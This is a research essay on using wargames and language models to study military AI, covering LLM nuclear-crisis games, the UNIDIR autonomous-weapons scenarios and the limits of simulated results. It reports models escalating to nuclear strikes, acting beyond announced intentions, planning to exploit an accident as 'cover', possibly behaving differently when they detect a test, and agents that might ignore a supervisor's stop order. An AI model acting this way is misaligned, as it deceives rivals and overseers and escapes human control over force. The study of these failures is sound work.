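These early experiments are not fully independent of one another. Jacquelyn Schneider, who ran the CNAS exercise on drone boats, co-wrote both Stanford papers, and George Mason adapted its scenario from her wargaming programme.

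### Nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested a newer generation of models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since overtaken these three, as Payne expected they soon would.

The players led two nuclear-armed states, Alpha and Beta, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

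Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows how often it reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Nuclear threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row is easy to misread because only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the game's accident rule, which sometimes moved an action up the scale at random. It had chosen a final warning in one case and a series of tactical nuclear strikes in the other. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he corrects this in the main text.

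Eight of the 30 options involved a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. Models that were losing did sometimes reduce their violence.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the scenario. In games without a deadline, it was restrained, reaching the level of tactical nuclear strikes in one of six appearances, and it lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games.

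The models also wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, in which they discussed credibility, reputation and what the rival probably believed. Claude's announcements matched its actions 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but once the crisis became nuclear it usually did more than it had announced. GPT-5.2 often noted that its restraint was encouraging its rival, but continued to show restraint. After accidents, which only the affected player knew about, models sometimes planned to exploit the confusion. Claude wrote that its unintended escalation might provide "cover" for a deliberate one. In the Green-Land roleplay, nobody believed the state that claimed an accident. Claude's remark suggests another reason to doubt such claims, because even a genuine accident can be useful to the side that caused it.

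It is less clear whether such passages explain the choices. Payne had the models write their assessments before they chose, so the assessments can't be justifications written entirely afterwards. But a model can write a sensible assessment and then act on something else, as GPT-5.2 apparently did. Rivera and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons are probably not an accurate guide to why it chose an action.

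### Wording, menus and scores

A person playing a president draws on a lifetime of knowledge and fear, while a model draws on its training and the prompt, so a single sentence in the prompt can strongly influence its decisions. In one of Payne's games, Claude quoted a line from its briefing, "this opportunity may not come again", and described it as an instruction to press its advantage. Payne counts this sort of reasoning as support for a theory about how rising powers behave, but Claude may only have been responding to the wording of its briefing.

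The same problem affects the "personalities" in his results. Gemini referred to its own "intuitive with bravado" style, but that phrase comes from the profile of Beta's leader. Payne replies that each model kept its distinctive behaviour whichever state it led. That is a fair answer about differences between the models, but it doesn't show how any of them would have played a leader with a duller profile.

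The effect of deadlines is also hard to separate fully from the effect of the rest of the scenario, as Payne acknowledges. In one scenario with a deadline, players were told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that all options must be considered when the alternative was the destruction of the nation. The scenarios without deadlines included less drastic threats, such as damage to a state's reputation. But the deadline probably had some effect of its own, because GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a timed race for mineral deposits, where losing would have been expensive but would not have destroyed the nation.

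The number of games that "went nuclear" also depends heavily on how many nuclear options the organiser wrote and how long the game lasted. Six of Payne's 30 options count as a tactical nuclear strike or higher. A player who picked at random would choose at least one of them in about 91% of 11-turn games, and 11 turns was the average length of a game with a deadline. The models were clearly not picking at random, since they never chose any of the eight concessions. Lamparth and colleagues, by contrast, gave their models no nuclear option.

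The rules of Payne's game also rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A state could even win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, as long as its rival did not do the same that turn. A model's refusal to make concessions could therefore reflect either a dangerous disposition or a strategy suited to the rules.

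Finally, the scoring can change which model looks dangerous. Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above an actual campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, so a model that only made the threat counts as having reached the level of nuclear use. He mentions three threats that carried less weight in the game because neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon. The published rates may therefore overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons.

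In Rivera and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Base have similar escalation scores, although GPT-4-Base made 17 times as many nuclear attacks. GPT-4 never used violence, yet its score is more than twice that of Llama-2-Chat, which used nuclear weapons and still has the lowest score of all. The score adds up actions, and GPT-4 took roughly three times as many as Llama-2-Chat, including a lot of minor posturing, so the score is a poor basis for choosing a military adviser.

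Not every change of wording matters. Rivera and colleagues tried seven variations on their prompt, such as removing the nations' goals or history, and none significantly changed a model's average escalation score, though removing the goals made GPT-3.5 take fewer severe actions. Lamparth and colleagues found that describing the players as pacifists changed nothing, but adding the president's priorities made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often. Those priorities included avoiding escalation, but the first was to protect American lives, which could be read as a reason to fire early, though the president probably didn't intend that.

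### When a model takes the crisis for a test

A model may also behave differently if something in the prompt suggests that the crisis isn't real. Its training text includes novels, game manuals and accounts of Cold War exercises, and a prompt about State Alpha and State Beta is more like those than like an embassy cable. In an extreme case, GPT-4-Base filled in its private reasoning with the opening text of *Star Wars*. A more capable model might detect the same cues without any sign of it in its output.

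The error could go in either direction. A model that treats the crisis as a game might use nuclear weapons freely to win, while one that recognises a safety test might be more careful than it would be in service, leading its developers to trust it too much.

These experiments provide little evidence about which is more likely. Rivera and colleagues normally told the models that their actions would have real consequences. When they added a sentence saying that everything was a simulation, GPT-3.5 may have taken fewer severe actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the simulated players were only role-playing, and this made no difference to their main results. Both tests measured how models respond to what researchers tell them, so they don't show what a model does when it works out for itself that it is being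 tested.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) puts real states in the decision-maker's role. This might help, since it brings the questions closer to those a staff might ask, but many wargames also use real countries. A better check would be to hide the same decision in an ordinary request for staff work, with maps, routine reports and irrelevant correspondence, and compare the model's answer with the one it gives in a game.

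### The case for running it again

With language models as players, researchers can repeat a game as often as their budget allows. Lin-Greenberg's drone experiment had seven teams, while Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 simulated games for each set of instructions and could change one sentence and run all 80 again. A fresh copy of a model also has no record of the previous game, so researchers can replay a scenario under a new rule without the foreknowledge an officer would bring to a second game.

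However, running 80 games with one model is closer to asking one unusual player the same question 80 times than to running games with 80 teams. The repetition gives a more precise estimate of what that player tends to do, but it cannot supply the variety that was missing when simulated pacifists and sociopaths made the same choices.

Researchers can repeat a game many times with language models, but they don't always do so. Most of Payne's 21 games used a combination of two models and a scenario that he ran only once, and he says 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* repeats its runs and shuffles the order of the answers, so that a model's preference for the first option isn't mistaken for a strategy.

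A working group's most promising use of language models is probably to look for loopholes. The group could give a model its draft rule, tell it to find a way around the rule, and repeat the game a few hundred times. If in one run the model covered the convoy road with smoke, the group could judge that idea on its merits, even if a typical commander would not have thought of it, because a single commander could exploit the loophole.

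A model's sensitivity to wording is useful to know about if it will serve as an adviser, even if it looks like a defect in a substitute player. Lamparth and colleagues make this point about their own results. Two staff officers who describe the same crisis in slightly different words may get different recommendations and never find out. The language of the question might matter as well. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English and investigates whether asking in Japanese makes a model more restrained. If it does, allies who consulted the same model in different languages could receive conflicting advice.

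### Rules for models that advise on force

The experiments give good support to a rule that no language model may order the use of force. The argument rests on the sudden changes that researchers found in several generations of models and could not predict. It doesn't depend on the exact rates of nuclear use, which are doubtful for the reasons above. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that a model acting as an agent might ignore a direct order from its supervisor. If so, being able to tell a model to stop is not enough, and it is safer not to connect the model to the weapons.

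Payne remarks that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, so banning this would require governments to give up little. Rules about using models for advice would matter more in practice because, as Rivera and colleagues warn, automation bias could leave decisions effectively to the model even under a ban.

A useful requirement would be to test an advisory model under several wordings, deadlines and languages before a military staff relies on it. GPT-5.2 would have looked safe to a tester who used only scenarios without deadlines. Under the testing practices of December 2024, a deadline could reasonably count as a different operational environment and so call for new tests. The staff would also have to repeat the tests whenever the developer replaced the model, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved very differently despite coming from the same company.

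A staff could also keep the prompt with the recommendation, so that a commander who reads "strike now" can see what someone asked the model. The George Mason game suggests that looking for omissions in a plan people have already written is a reasonable use of models.

Other risks besides escalation are worth testing. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the design of Rivera and colleagues to examine legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in models' military decisions. A group drafting rules on distinction or proportionality would probably learn more from that study than from another count of how often models launch nuclear strikes.

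Rules between states are harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that no method exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, and that arms control agreements would be unenforceable if states used such models today. The first claim is consistent with these experiments, but the second goes too far, because inspectors can count missiles or drone boats whatever software advises the government that owns them. An agreement about the advice itself would be much harder to check.

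We can learn very little about human leaders from these results. Payne found no sign in his models of the taboo against any use of nuclear weapons, and he raises the possibility that the human taboo is weaker than it appears, because no crisis since 1945 has tested it hard enough. That may be true, but no people played his games, so they are not evidence for it. Payne himself suggests that the models may have lacked the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

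## What do scenarios show about human control of weapons?

Applying the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" requires a context. The June 2026 version of the CCW draft therefore lists the "operational context" among the factors that determine how much control is appropriate. UNIDIR published its Scenario Compendium the same month to give states example contexts in which to apply the phrase.

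The project followed two UNIDIR studies from 2025: a literature review by Netta Goussac and Magdalena Pacholska, and a report by Yasmin Afina on regional consultations. Persi Paoli and colleagues then consulted at least 23 military, technical, legal and academic experts between September 2025 and January 2026. Nine governments and Microsoft supported the work.

### What UNIDIR included and left out

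The compendium has 29 scenarios set in a war between the fictional states of Alpha and Beta, with ten on land, 11 at sea and eight in the air. They include an assault on apartment buildings, the interception of a merchant ship and a strike on a senior commander. Another volume, also divided into land, sea and air, covers a conflict between Alpha and an insurgent force called the Delta Armed Group.

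Each scenario starts with a military task, and an autonomous weapon is only one possible means of carrying it out. In one scenario, Alpha wants to disable an air-defence system that Beta has placed on top of a hydroelectric dam, where a civilian crew keeps the power running. The facilitator can decide that Alpha knows where the workers are, that some are in the maintenance area during the attack, or that their movements are unpredictable. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend adding such complications gradually and recording every change, so that nobody mistakes a conclusion about a modified case for one about the original.

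The scenarios leave out weapons and doctrine, which each state supplies for itself, as well as rules of engagement, targeting procedures and standards for legal review. An army can ask whether it could lawfully use a weapon it already has at the dam, or it can start from the task and work out what a lawful weapon would need, such as how precisely it must stay within a boundary. Because all states work from the same basic facts, two that reach different answers can look for the cause in their weapons, their doctrine or their reading of the law.

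These omissions help explain why the compendium offers no legal conclusions. Whether Alpha may attack the dam depends partly on the warhead's size and the commander's orders, which the scenario doesn't specify. Even with those details, lawyers from different states could disagree, as the 2025 studies found. A UN institute would also have taken sides in a negotiation it was trying to assist if it had published its own verdicts. Persi Paoli and colleagues leave the legal assessment entirely to users and tell facilitators not to steer them. The drawback is that users have no published answers to check against, so a state that is lenient with itself could find its weapon lawful in every scenario.

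### The convoy at the canal bridge

The convoy in earlier sections comes from the scenario "Attack against high-value convoy". Beta supplies its front line through the Delta Corridor, an area of farms, villages, irrigation canals and narrow roads. Some civilians still drive there despite advice to leave. Alpha expects a convoy at night with two armoured vehicles, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles, one of which carries munitions or air-defence parts. Alpha's mission is to destroy the convoy before it reaches its distribution point, and the best place to attack is a canal bridge.

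The target list includes the vehicle carrying the munitions, which is probably the main reason to attack. Alpha's forces may strike only military objectives they have positively identified, and nobody knows which vehicle it is. Yet one of the four suggested uses of an autonomous weapon is to find and attack it.

A group working through the case has to add a weapon. Suppose Alpha has a drone that circles over a road and compares each vehicle with a stored profile. When it finds a match, it alerts its crew and attacks 15 seconds later unless they cancel. The drone can strike twice. The officer in charge starts with cautious settings: a profile of Beta's armoured vehicles, 500 metres of road around the bridge, ten minutes of flight and a working radio link. One civilian vehicle crosses this stretch every five minutes on average. The compendium doesn't include these details about the drone or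 the traffic, so a group would have to record them as its own additions.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. The ICRC therefore wants users to vouch for every possible strike in advance, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. With these settings, the officer can probably do so, because armoured vehicles are military by nature, she can find out what lies along 500 metres of road, and little is likely to change in ten minutes. She can call off the attack before launch, while the drone is circling, or in the 15 seconds after it finds a match.

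If she extends the flight to an hour, about 12 civilian vehicles will pass instead of two. If the software would mistake one in 50 civilian vehicles for an armoured one, the chance of at least one false match rises from 4% to about 22%. The forecast also predicts thicker cloud within the hour, so she can't assume the sensors will work as well as they did at launch. The longer flight mainly makes it harder to foresee what will change before a strike. The crew can still cancel within 15 seconds of a match, provided somebody stays alert for the whole hour.

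Suppose instead that she keeps the ten minutes but extends the area to five kilometres of road, in case the convoy takes another route. Proportionality becomes harder to judge because the expected harm depends on where the drone strikes. At the bridge, she might consider the farmers who rely on the canal, since the ICRC counts indirect harm that an attacker could reasonably foresee. Along five kilometres, she would have to assess every house and junction in a similar way. The crew could still cancel, but they would have 15 seconds to assess a place that nobody had studied, so it is better to intervene when she draws the boundary.

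Changing the target type causes problems with distinction. Suppose the officer returns to the original time and area but loads a profile of military cargo trucks, which can look like commercial ones. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates a weapon against a type of military vehicle and could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. On this view, she could break the law by launching, even if the drone happened to hit a military truck. The 15 seconds help little because the crew sees the same ambiguous shape in the same poor light. She has to choose a different profile before launch.

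No profile would identify the commercial vehicle carrying the munitions, because only its cargo makes it a military objective and its shape does not reveal the cargo. An informer might identify it, but then a person would have chosen the target and the drone would only have to follow it. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it can lock on to a target that a person has already chosen.

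Finally, suppose the original settings are in place but Beta jams the radio link three minutes after launch. Attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Observers might see a bus pull up beside an armoured vehicle, but the crew could not call off the drone. Unless the drone stops its attack when the link fails, the launch was the last moment a human could intervene. If it does stop, Beta can save its convoy with a jammer, as it could with smoke in the earlier replay.

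Instead of the drone, Alpha might be able to use its armoured battalion, which is west of the corridor and has authority to attack. The ICRC argues that the rules on precautions may require using another feasible weapon or method if it would let people intervene before a strike and so reduce civilian harm. Feasibility depends partly on military considerations, so Alpha could take into account the danger to the battalion. But it couldn't justify using the drone simply by saying that the drone made intervention impossible.

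Diplomats often describe human control with three labels, which usually mean that a person approves each strike ("in the loop"), can stop the system ("on the loop") or can do neither ("out of the loop"). Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest these labels as one way to discuss control over identification, selection and engagement. In the convoy case, the crew is on the loop until Beta starts jamming and out of it afterwards, although the weapon and the flight are the same. A rule that permits weapons with a human on the loop therefore needs to specify what happens when the link fails.

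### Operating rules for the drone

The changes above suggest a set of draft rules. The figures suit this drone on this road, and another weapon would need different ones.

| Subject | Candidate rule | ICRC recommendation | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The drone switches off after ten minutes | Limit the duration | Limit the duration |
| Area | It attacks only on road that observers can see | Limit the area, and use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | Keep to a defined perimeter |
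| Targets | It attacks only armoured vehicles | Only objects that are military by nature, and never people | Restrict use to "military objects" |
| Strikes | It stops after two | Limit the scale of the operation | Limit the number of engagements |
| Suspension | The crew suspends it if a civilian vehicle enters or observers lose sight of the road, and it stops itself if the link fails | Effective supervision and timely intervention, with self-destruction or neutralisation where necessary | Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction |
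| Reactivation | An officer makes a new decision on current information | Not on its list | No rule |

Scenarios are especially useful for the last rule. Suppose the crew suspends the drone because a milk lorry is approaching, and the lorry leaves three minutes later. If the drone then resumes on a timer, nobody has judged whether the attack is lawful again. The ICRC's reasoning about activation suggests that switching the weapon back on should require a fresh legal assessment. An officer could make that assessment only if observers could see the whole stretch again and the reason for the suspension had gone. The original ten minutes should also keep running during a suspension, or a crew could prolong the mission by suspending it repeatedly. Beta might exploit this by delaying its convoy until the time ran out, but Alpha could then plan and approve another flight.

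The limit on strikes matters because, if the first strike blocks the bridge and traps the convoy, the second may bring less military advantage than the officer expected at launch. The ICRC would let her consider the advantage of both strikes together if they serve a connected purpose, such as destroying one composite target. A convoy might qualify, but two unrelated trucks on the same road probably would not.

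The ICRC's limits and the diplomats' draft differ most in how they protect civilians. Alpha could argue under the draft that a narrow perimeter and a short flight made civilian harm unlikely enough. The ICRC's proposal would bar Alpha from using the drone while civilians were on the road. A strict reading of the proposal might rule out the site altogether, because the bridge is normally a civilian object.

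This would make the launch decision much easier to check, but with a serious military disadvantage. In another land scenario, Alpha wants to break through a line of trenches and bunkers in mountains with no civilians nearby. Many of the targets are soldiers, and the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that such weapons cannot reliably recognise when someone is surrendering or wounded. The ban would therefore also prevent Alpha from using autonomous weapons for much of this attack. Supporters of the ICRC's position could reply that this is the purpose of the ban.

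The ICRC also limits targets to objects that are military by nature, which excludes the commercial vehicle carrying the munitions. Diplomats wrote "military objects" without defining the term, so Alpha could claim that a vehicle full of missiles is one.

Human control also depends on whether the officer can predict what the weapon will do. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) argues for restoring language from an earlier draft, which called for the weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. The December draft still says that users must be able to anticipate and control the effects, which partly overlaps with the earlier wording. But if the drone started matching different vehicles as the cloud thickened, an officer who could not find out why would have trouble deciding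 whether to reactivate it. Human Rights Watch also objects that under the draft states must ensure human control, but systems that lack it are not clearly prohibited.

### Does approving a target amount to controlling it?

Several of these rules rely on a crew noticing the machine's mistake in time. A German project lets people try a similar task. Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German defence research institute, set up an expert panel on responsible technology for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European programme meant to replace aircraft such as the Eurofighter from 2040. According to Fraunhofer FKIE, the panel began in 2019 and has included people from the German defence and foreign ministries, universities and think tanks. Airbus then hired FKIE and the company DMI Solutions to build a demonstrator. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for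 AI in defence*, the aim was to lay foundations for the future certification and ethical approval of FCAS.

*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which the user plays the operator of a drone that flies ahead of the main force to find enemy air defences. The video comes from an Airbus pilot-training simulator and shows military vehicles among civilian infrastructure. Target-recognition software marks objects it classifies as air-defence systems, and the user confirms each detection, rejects it or marks it for further investigation. A heatmap shows which parts of the image most influenced the software's detections.

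The task is hard for a person too. The vehicle is the SA-22, a Russian system with missiles and guns. FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021) notes that the SA-22 can fire four to six seconds after acquiring a target and that a tarpaulin may hide its weapons. The user must also review as many detections as possible in a limited time, according to slides the FCAS Forum presented in Berlin that October.

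Osswald and colleagues report no results from users. The program records people's reactions, but the paper does not give the number of participants, error rates or a comparison between people who saw the heatmaps and people who did not. This seems partly due to the demonstrator's purpose, which the FCAS Forum (2023) slides describe as showing ethically relevant requirements and making users familiar with AI. The demonstrator can start a useful discussion, but it provides no evidence that explanations help people catch errors.

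Users have reason to be cautious about the heatmaps. Airbus supplied the recognition software as a black box, so the developers used a method called LIME, which builds a simpler model of how the software behaves on variations of a given image. A heatmap might show that the software was reacting to the road instead of the vehicle. But if it highlights the vehicle, the software may still have misidentified a lorry, and the user may be more inclined to accept the mistake because the explanation looks sensible.

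Experiments outside the project show that people can rely too much on machine advice. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In the convoy case, a crew that looks only at the vehicle the software has marked may similarly overlook the bus beside it.

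The effect varies from person to person. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the results may not apply to trained crews in combat. But they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make operators more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

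Counting how often operators are right can also hide a lack of control. Suppose the software marks 100 vehicles as targets, of which 90 are military and ten are civilian lorries. An operator who approves everything is right 90% of the time but contributes nothing. Another operator rejects eight of the lorries and, by mistake, five military vehicles. She is right 93% of the time, but she has prevented eight unlawful strikes. To find out whether its operators control the outcome, an army should therefore measure how many of the software's mistakes they catch.

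Human control also depends on how much time the operator has. An operator with ten minutes for 100 detections has six seconds for each, which may be enough to press a button but is hardly enough to check a second source. The CCW draft calls on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" but proposes no method. A working group could suggest a maximum number of detections per operator per minute, or require the operator to look at the scene before seeing what the machine has marked. It could test either idea with a demonstrator like the German one by planting errors and comparing results.

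An operator who approves a target can control the outcome only if she has enough time and some information besides the machine's suggestion. Without them, every strike will still be recorded as approved by a human, and an investigator may blame her for mistakes she had little chance of catching.

### Making control concrete, or making the weapons normal

UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) presents the compendium as a way to examine legal compliance in concrete situations after more than a decade of international discussion. The convoy case supports this claim because it makes diplomats decide what the drone should do when its link fails, while they could agree on "control" without ever discussing jammers. Persi Paoli and colleagues add that ready-made scenarios are especially useful to states with little capacity to model their own. Those states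 might otherwise have to argue from examples supplied by countries that build the weapons.

Critics could object that a catalogue of uses makes autonomous weapons seem like ordinary equipment. UNIDIR first announced the publication as a "field manual", which usually suggests instructions for soldiers. In the finished version, Persi Paoli and colleagues state that they do not endorse the weapons and that their analysis has to include possible uses. They also leave open whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one.

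The format is still open to criticism. Each scenario examined here includes a table of roles for autonomous weapons but no matching table of alternatives. Some questions are about whether engineers have programmed the weapon not to attack medical personnel or people who are out of action. These are sensible questions for an engineer, but they can make a disputed legal judgement seem like a missing software feature. Facilitators are also supposed to redirect participants who drift into general political debate about autonomous weapons. That keeps the exercise focused, but it excludes the view that states should not build some of these weapons even if they could use them lawfully.

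The settings chosen for scenarios can also limit which uses of a weapon the rules cover. The ICRC (2026) warns that weapons designed to target people could also be used in policing, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. All of UNIDIR's scenarios take place in armed conflict, where soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers without waiting for a last resort. A group that used only these scenarios could write careful rules for the battlefield without considering how police might use the same weapons.

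The criticism is a reason to make small changes to how groups use the scenarios. Before choosing an autonomous weapon to attack the convoy, a group could plan the attack with Alpha's armoured battalion and ask what the drone would improve. It could also record cases where it found no lawful settings for the drone, such as the attack on the unidentified vehicle carrying munitions. Those cases would help diplomats decide which uses to prohibit.

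## How far can a simulated result be trusted?

A wargame mixes real events with invented ones. Suppose a working group is testing the rule that an army must retest a weapon before using it in a "different operational environment". Two officers read the phrase in opposite ways, and one fields a weapon that the other thinks must be retested first. Their disagreement is real even though the war and the weapon are invented, and the same words would probably divide real staffs. But if the umpire then announces that the weapon has hit a bus, the group has learned only what the umpire thinks the weapon would do.

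Rubel (2006), a former naval aviator who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, makes a similar distinction in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*. He points out that when players pass orders through a staff, they really are commanding and reporting. An analyst can therefore treat what they do as experimental data. The battle their orders set off is simulated, so the analyst has to treat it with more caution.

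### What a game can establish

One play is enough to show that something can happen, if the players brought it about and the game's assumptions are plausible. RAND's game about fast machines showed, for example, that commanders might hand over control to signal resolve. One play can also show that a rule is ambiguous or that people have overlooked a problem. In a homeland security game that Rubel describes, a state emergency agency discovered that it could not simply expect federal help but had to request it formally, which was also true outside the game.

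Most results are less solid. Rubel calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", meaning that it suggests possibilities and likely links between causes and effects. A government can't use it to estimate how often an outcome would occur in a real crisis, because a real crisis also depends on many accidents and pressures that the designers left out.

There is some dispute about whether games can help with prediction. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, see games as a way to study rare events for which evidence is hard to observe. Tecott (2022), reviewing their article in *Article Review 157*, reports that they recommend games for explaining why outcomes occur and advise against using them for prediction. She thinks they undersell the method. If repeated games reveal what causes a behaviour, she argues, they should also improve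 estimates of what a change in that cause would do. She is probably right, but games may still not reliably show how often the behaviour occurs. A game could exaggerate how often commanders order strikes and still show correctly that they order fewer when they have a hotline.

### Ten games without a nuclear strike

Suppose a group plays a crisis ten times and nobody uses a nuclear weapon. If the true rate of nuclear use were 26%, all ten games would still end without it about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to 26%. If an event never occurs in n games, the upper limit on its rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

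| Games played, none with the event | Highest rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

Four teams lost a drone in Lin-Greenberg's wargame. None of them recommended strikes, but four teams are too few to rule out that half of all such teams would. Even if an event never occurred among the 48 teams that Lamparth and colleagues assembled, its true rate could still be 6%, which is a lot if the event is a nuclear war. A single nuclear use in ten games is no easier to interpret, since it is consistent with any rate from about 0.3% to 45%.

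A group needs far fewer games to find flaws in a rule than to show that the rule works. If a loophole turns up in a fifth of all games, three games will expose it about half the time and ten will expose it 89% of the time. But if a hotline cut unwanted escalation from 40% of games to 20%, the organisers would need about 80 games with the hotline and 80 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

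The remedy is to repeat the game and assign the rule to some sessions at random. Lin-Greenberg and CSIS both assigned players at random, and the Project on Nuclear Issues held its exercise eight times. The public accounts of the US-China and China-Europe talks describe no repeated games. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, say that small runs with uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming because resources are limited. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) add a cultural reason in *Wargaming as a Methodology*: wargamers form "guild-like communities" that have often resisted advances in social science.

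Repeating a simulated game evens out chance but does not correct a faulty assumption built into it. A hundred games with the same faulty assumption are like a hundred weighings with a butcher's thumb on the scale, a comparison League and Dawson use for language models.

A group also cannot get a large enough sample by combining games that other people ran. Rubel imagines two games in which several small warships sink. One tested the ships' defences. In the other, the umpires sank the ships on purpose to see how the command system would handle the reports, so those losses are not evidence about the ships.

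### Players with nothing at stake

The people who would make decisions in a real crisis seldom have time to play, so organisers use substitutes. CSIS says its players' age, gender and type of national security experience may have skewed the results, and that it would have liked more players from outside the United States.

Rubel finds that experienced players also tend to be more aggressive in games than they would be in reality, partly because there are no real casualties. He also points out that no subordinate commander protests at a dangerous order, and that players know the game will end, so they don't need to save anything for afterward. In Cold War games, players on the American side often lost their amphibious ships because they had left them in exposed positions.

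Tecott also argues that even though designers can make players live with the results of their decisions, it is a leap to assume that leaders under the stress of seeing cities destroyed would act as the players did.

Players have little at stake in a game, so they may act more aggressively than they would in reality. Comparing games played with and without a rule removes part of this problem, because both groups of players have equally little at stake. The comparison fails if players are so aggressive that the rule can hardly change their behaviour. A hotline that would cut strikes from 50% to 30% in reality might cut them only from 95% to 90% in a game. Organisers can make players less reckless on the last move by not telling them it is the last.

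They can also ask players for their reasons. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the debrief after a game is essential, particularly for games that organisers play only once or twice, because much of their value lies in how and why people decided. If a commander explains that she fired because the software gave her ten seconds, the group can use that answer, but it can discard the result if her reason had nothing to do with the scenario, such as wanting the game to end.

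### The umpire's number

An umpire judging an ordinary battle can consult records of similar battles. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the common methods of judging outcomes become unreliable for novel problems with little experience or data behind them, such as information warfare and regional nuclear conflict. He also thinks organisers wrongly treat umpires as impartial controllers when they are the dominant players. Military AI is at least as novel as his examples, and the umpire's most important decision is often how well the AI works.

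Suppose a weapon that looks for armoured vehicles is used on a road with 20 civilian ones. If the umpire assumes that the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a target, the chance of at least one false match is 18%. If the umpire assumes one in ten, the chance is 88%. A group given the lower figure may decide that it hardly needs a rule about civilian traffic, while a group given the higher one may want to ban the weapon. Neither group has learned anything about real software, because the umpire assumed the error rate. The fixed 5% chance of a serious failure in the REAIM game has the same weakness.

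*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND game adapted from a commercial board game, with the rules and combat statistics changed to add robotic vehicles. Players fought a battle between American and Russian companies, once without the AI and once with it. The remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that the enemy could easily exploit, but this result came partly from the rules, because the designers had made such systems vulnerable to countermeasures such as jamming. A working group can learn more from the players' decision to send robotic vehicles ahead as bait, which suggests how commanders might treat machines they are willing to lose.

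Some umpires choose the result first and then decide how it came about. Rubel explains that if a game must reach a certain situation by the afternoon, the umpires may look at the morning's moves and work out what must have happened in between. This can be sensible in teaching, and players can still find defects in a plan. But a game run this way can't show who would win, or whether a safety rule would have prevented an accident that the umpires needed for the game.

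Using several umpires helps if they don't all share the same background. A shared background was the weakness of the Atlantic Council's team. Umpires should write down their estimates before they hear each other's. If one gives a drone a 30% chance of recognising a surrender and another gives it 80%, the group learns that its result depends on something nobody in the room knows. It can then play the move both ways and see whether the rule is useful in each case.

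*Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from the US defence information centre CSIAC, describes matrix games, in which players help to judge each move, much as they did in the REAIM game. The players' arguments make assumptions explicit, but a referee still sets the odds, and the debates take up everyone's time.

### What sponsors want to be true

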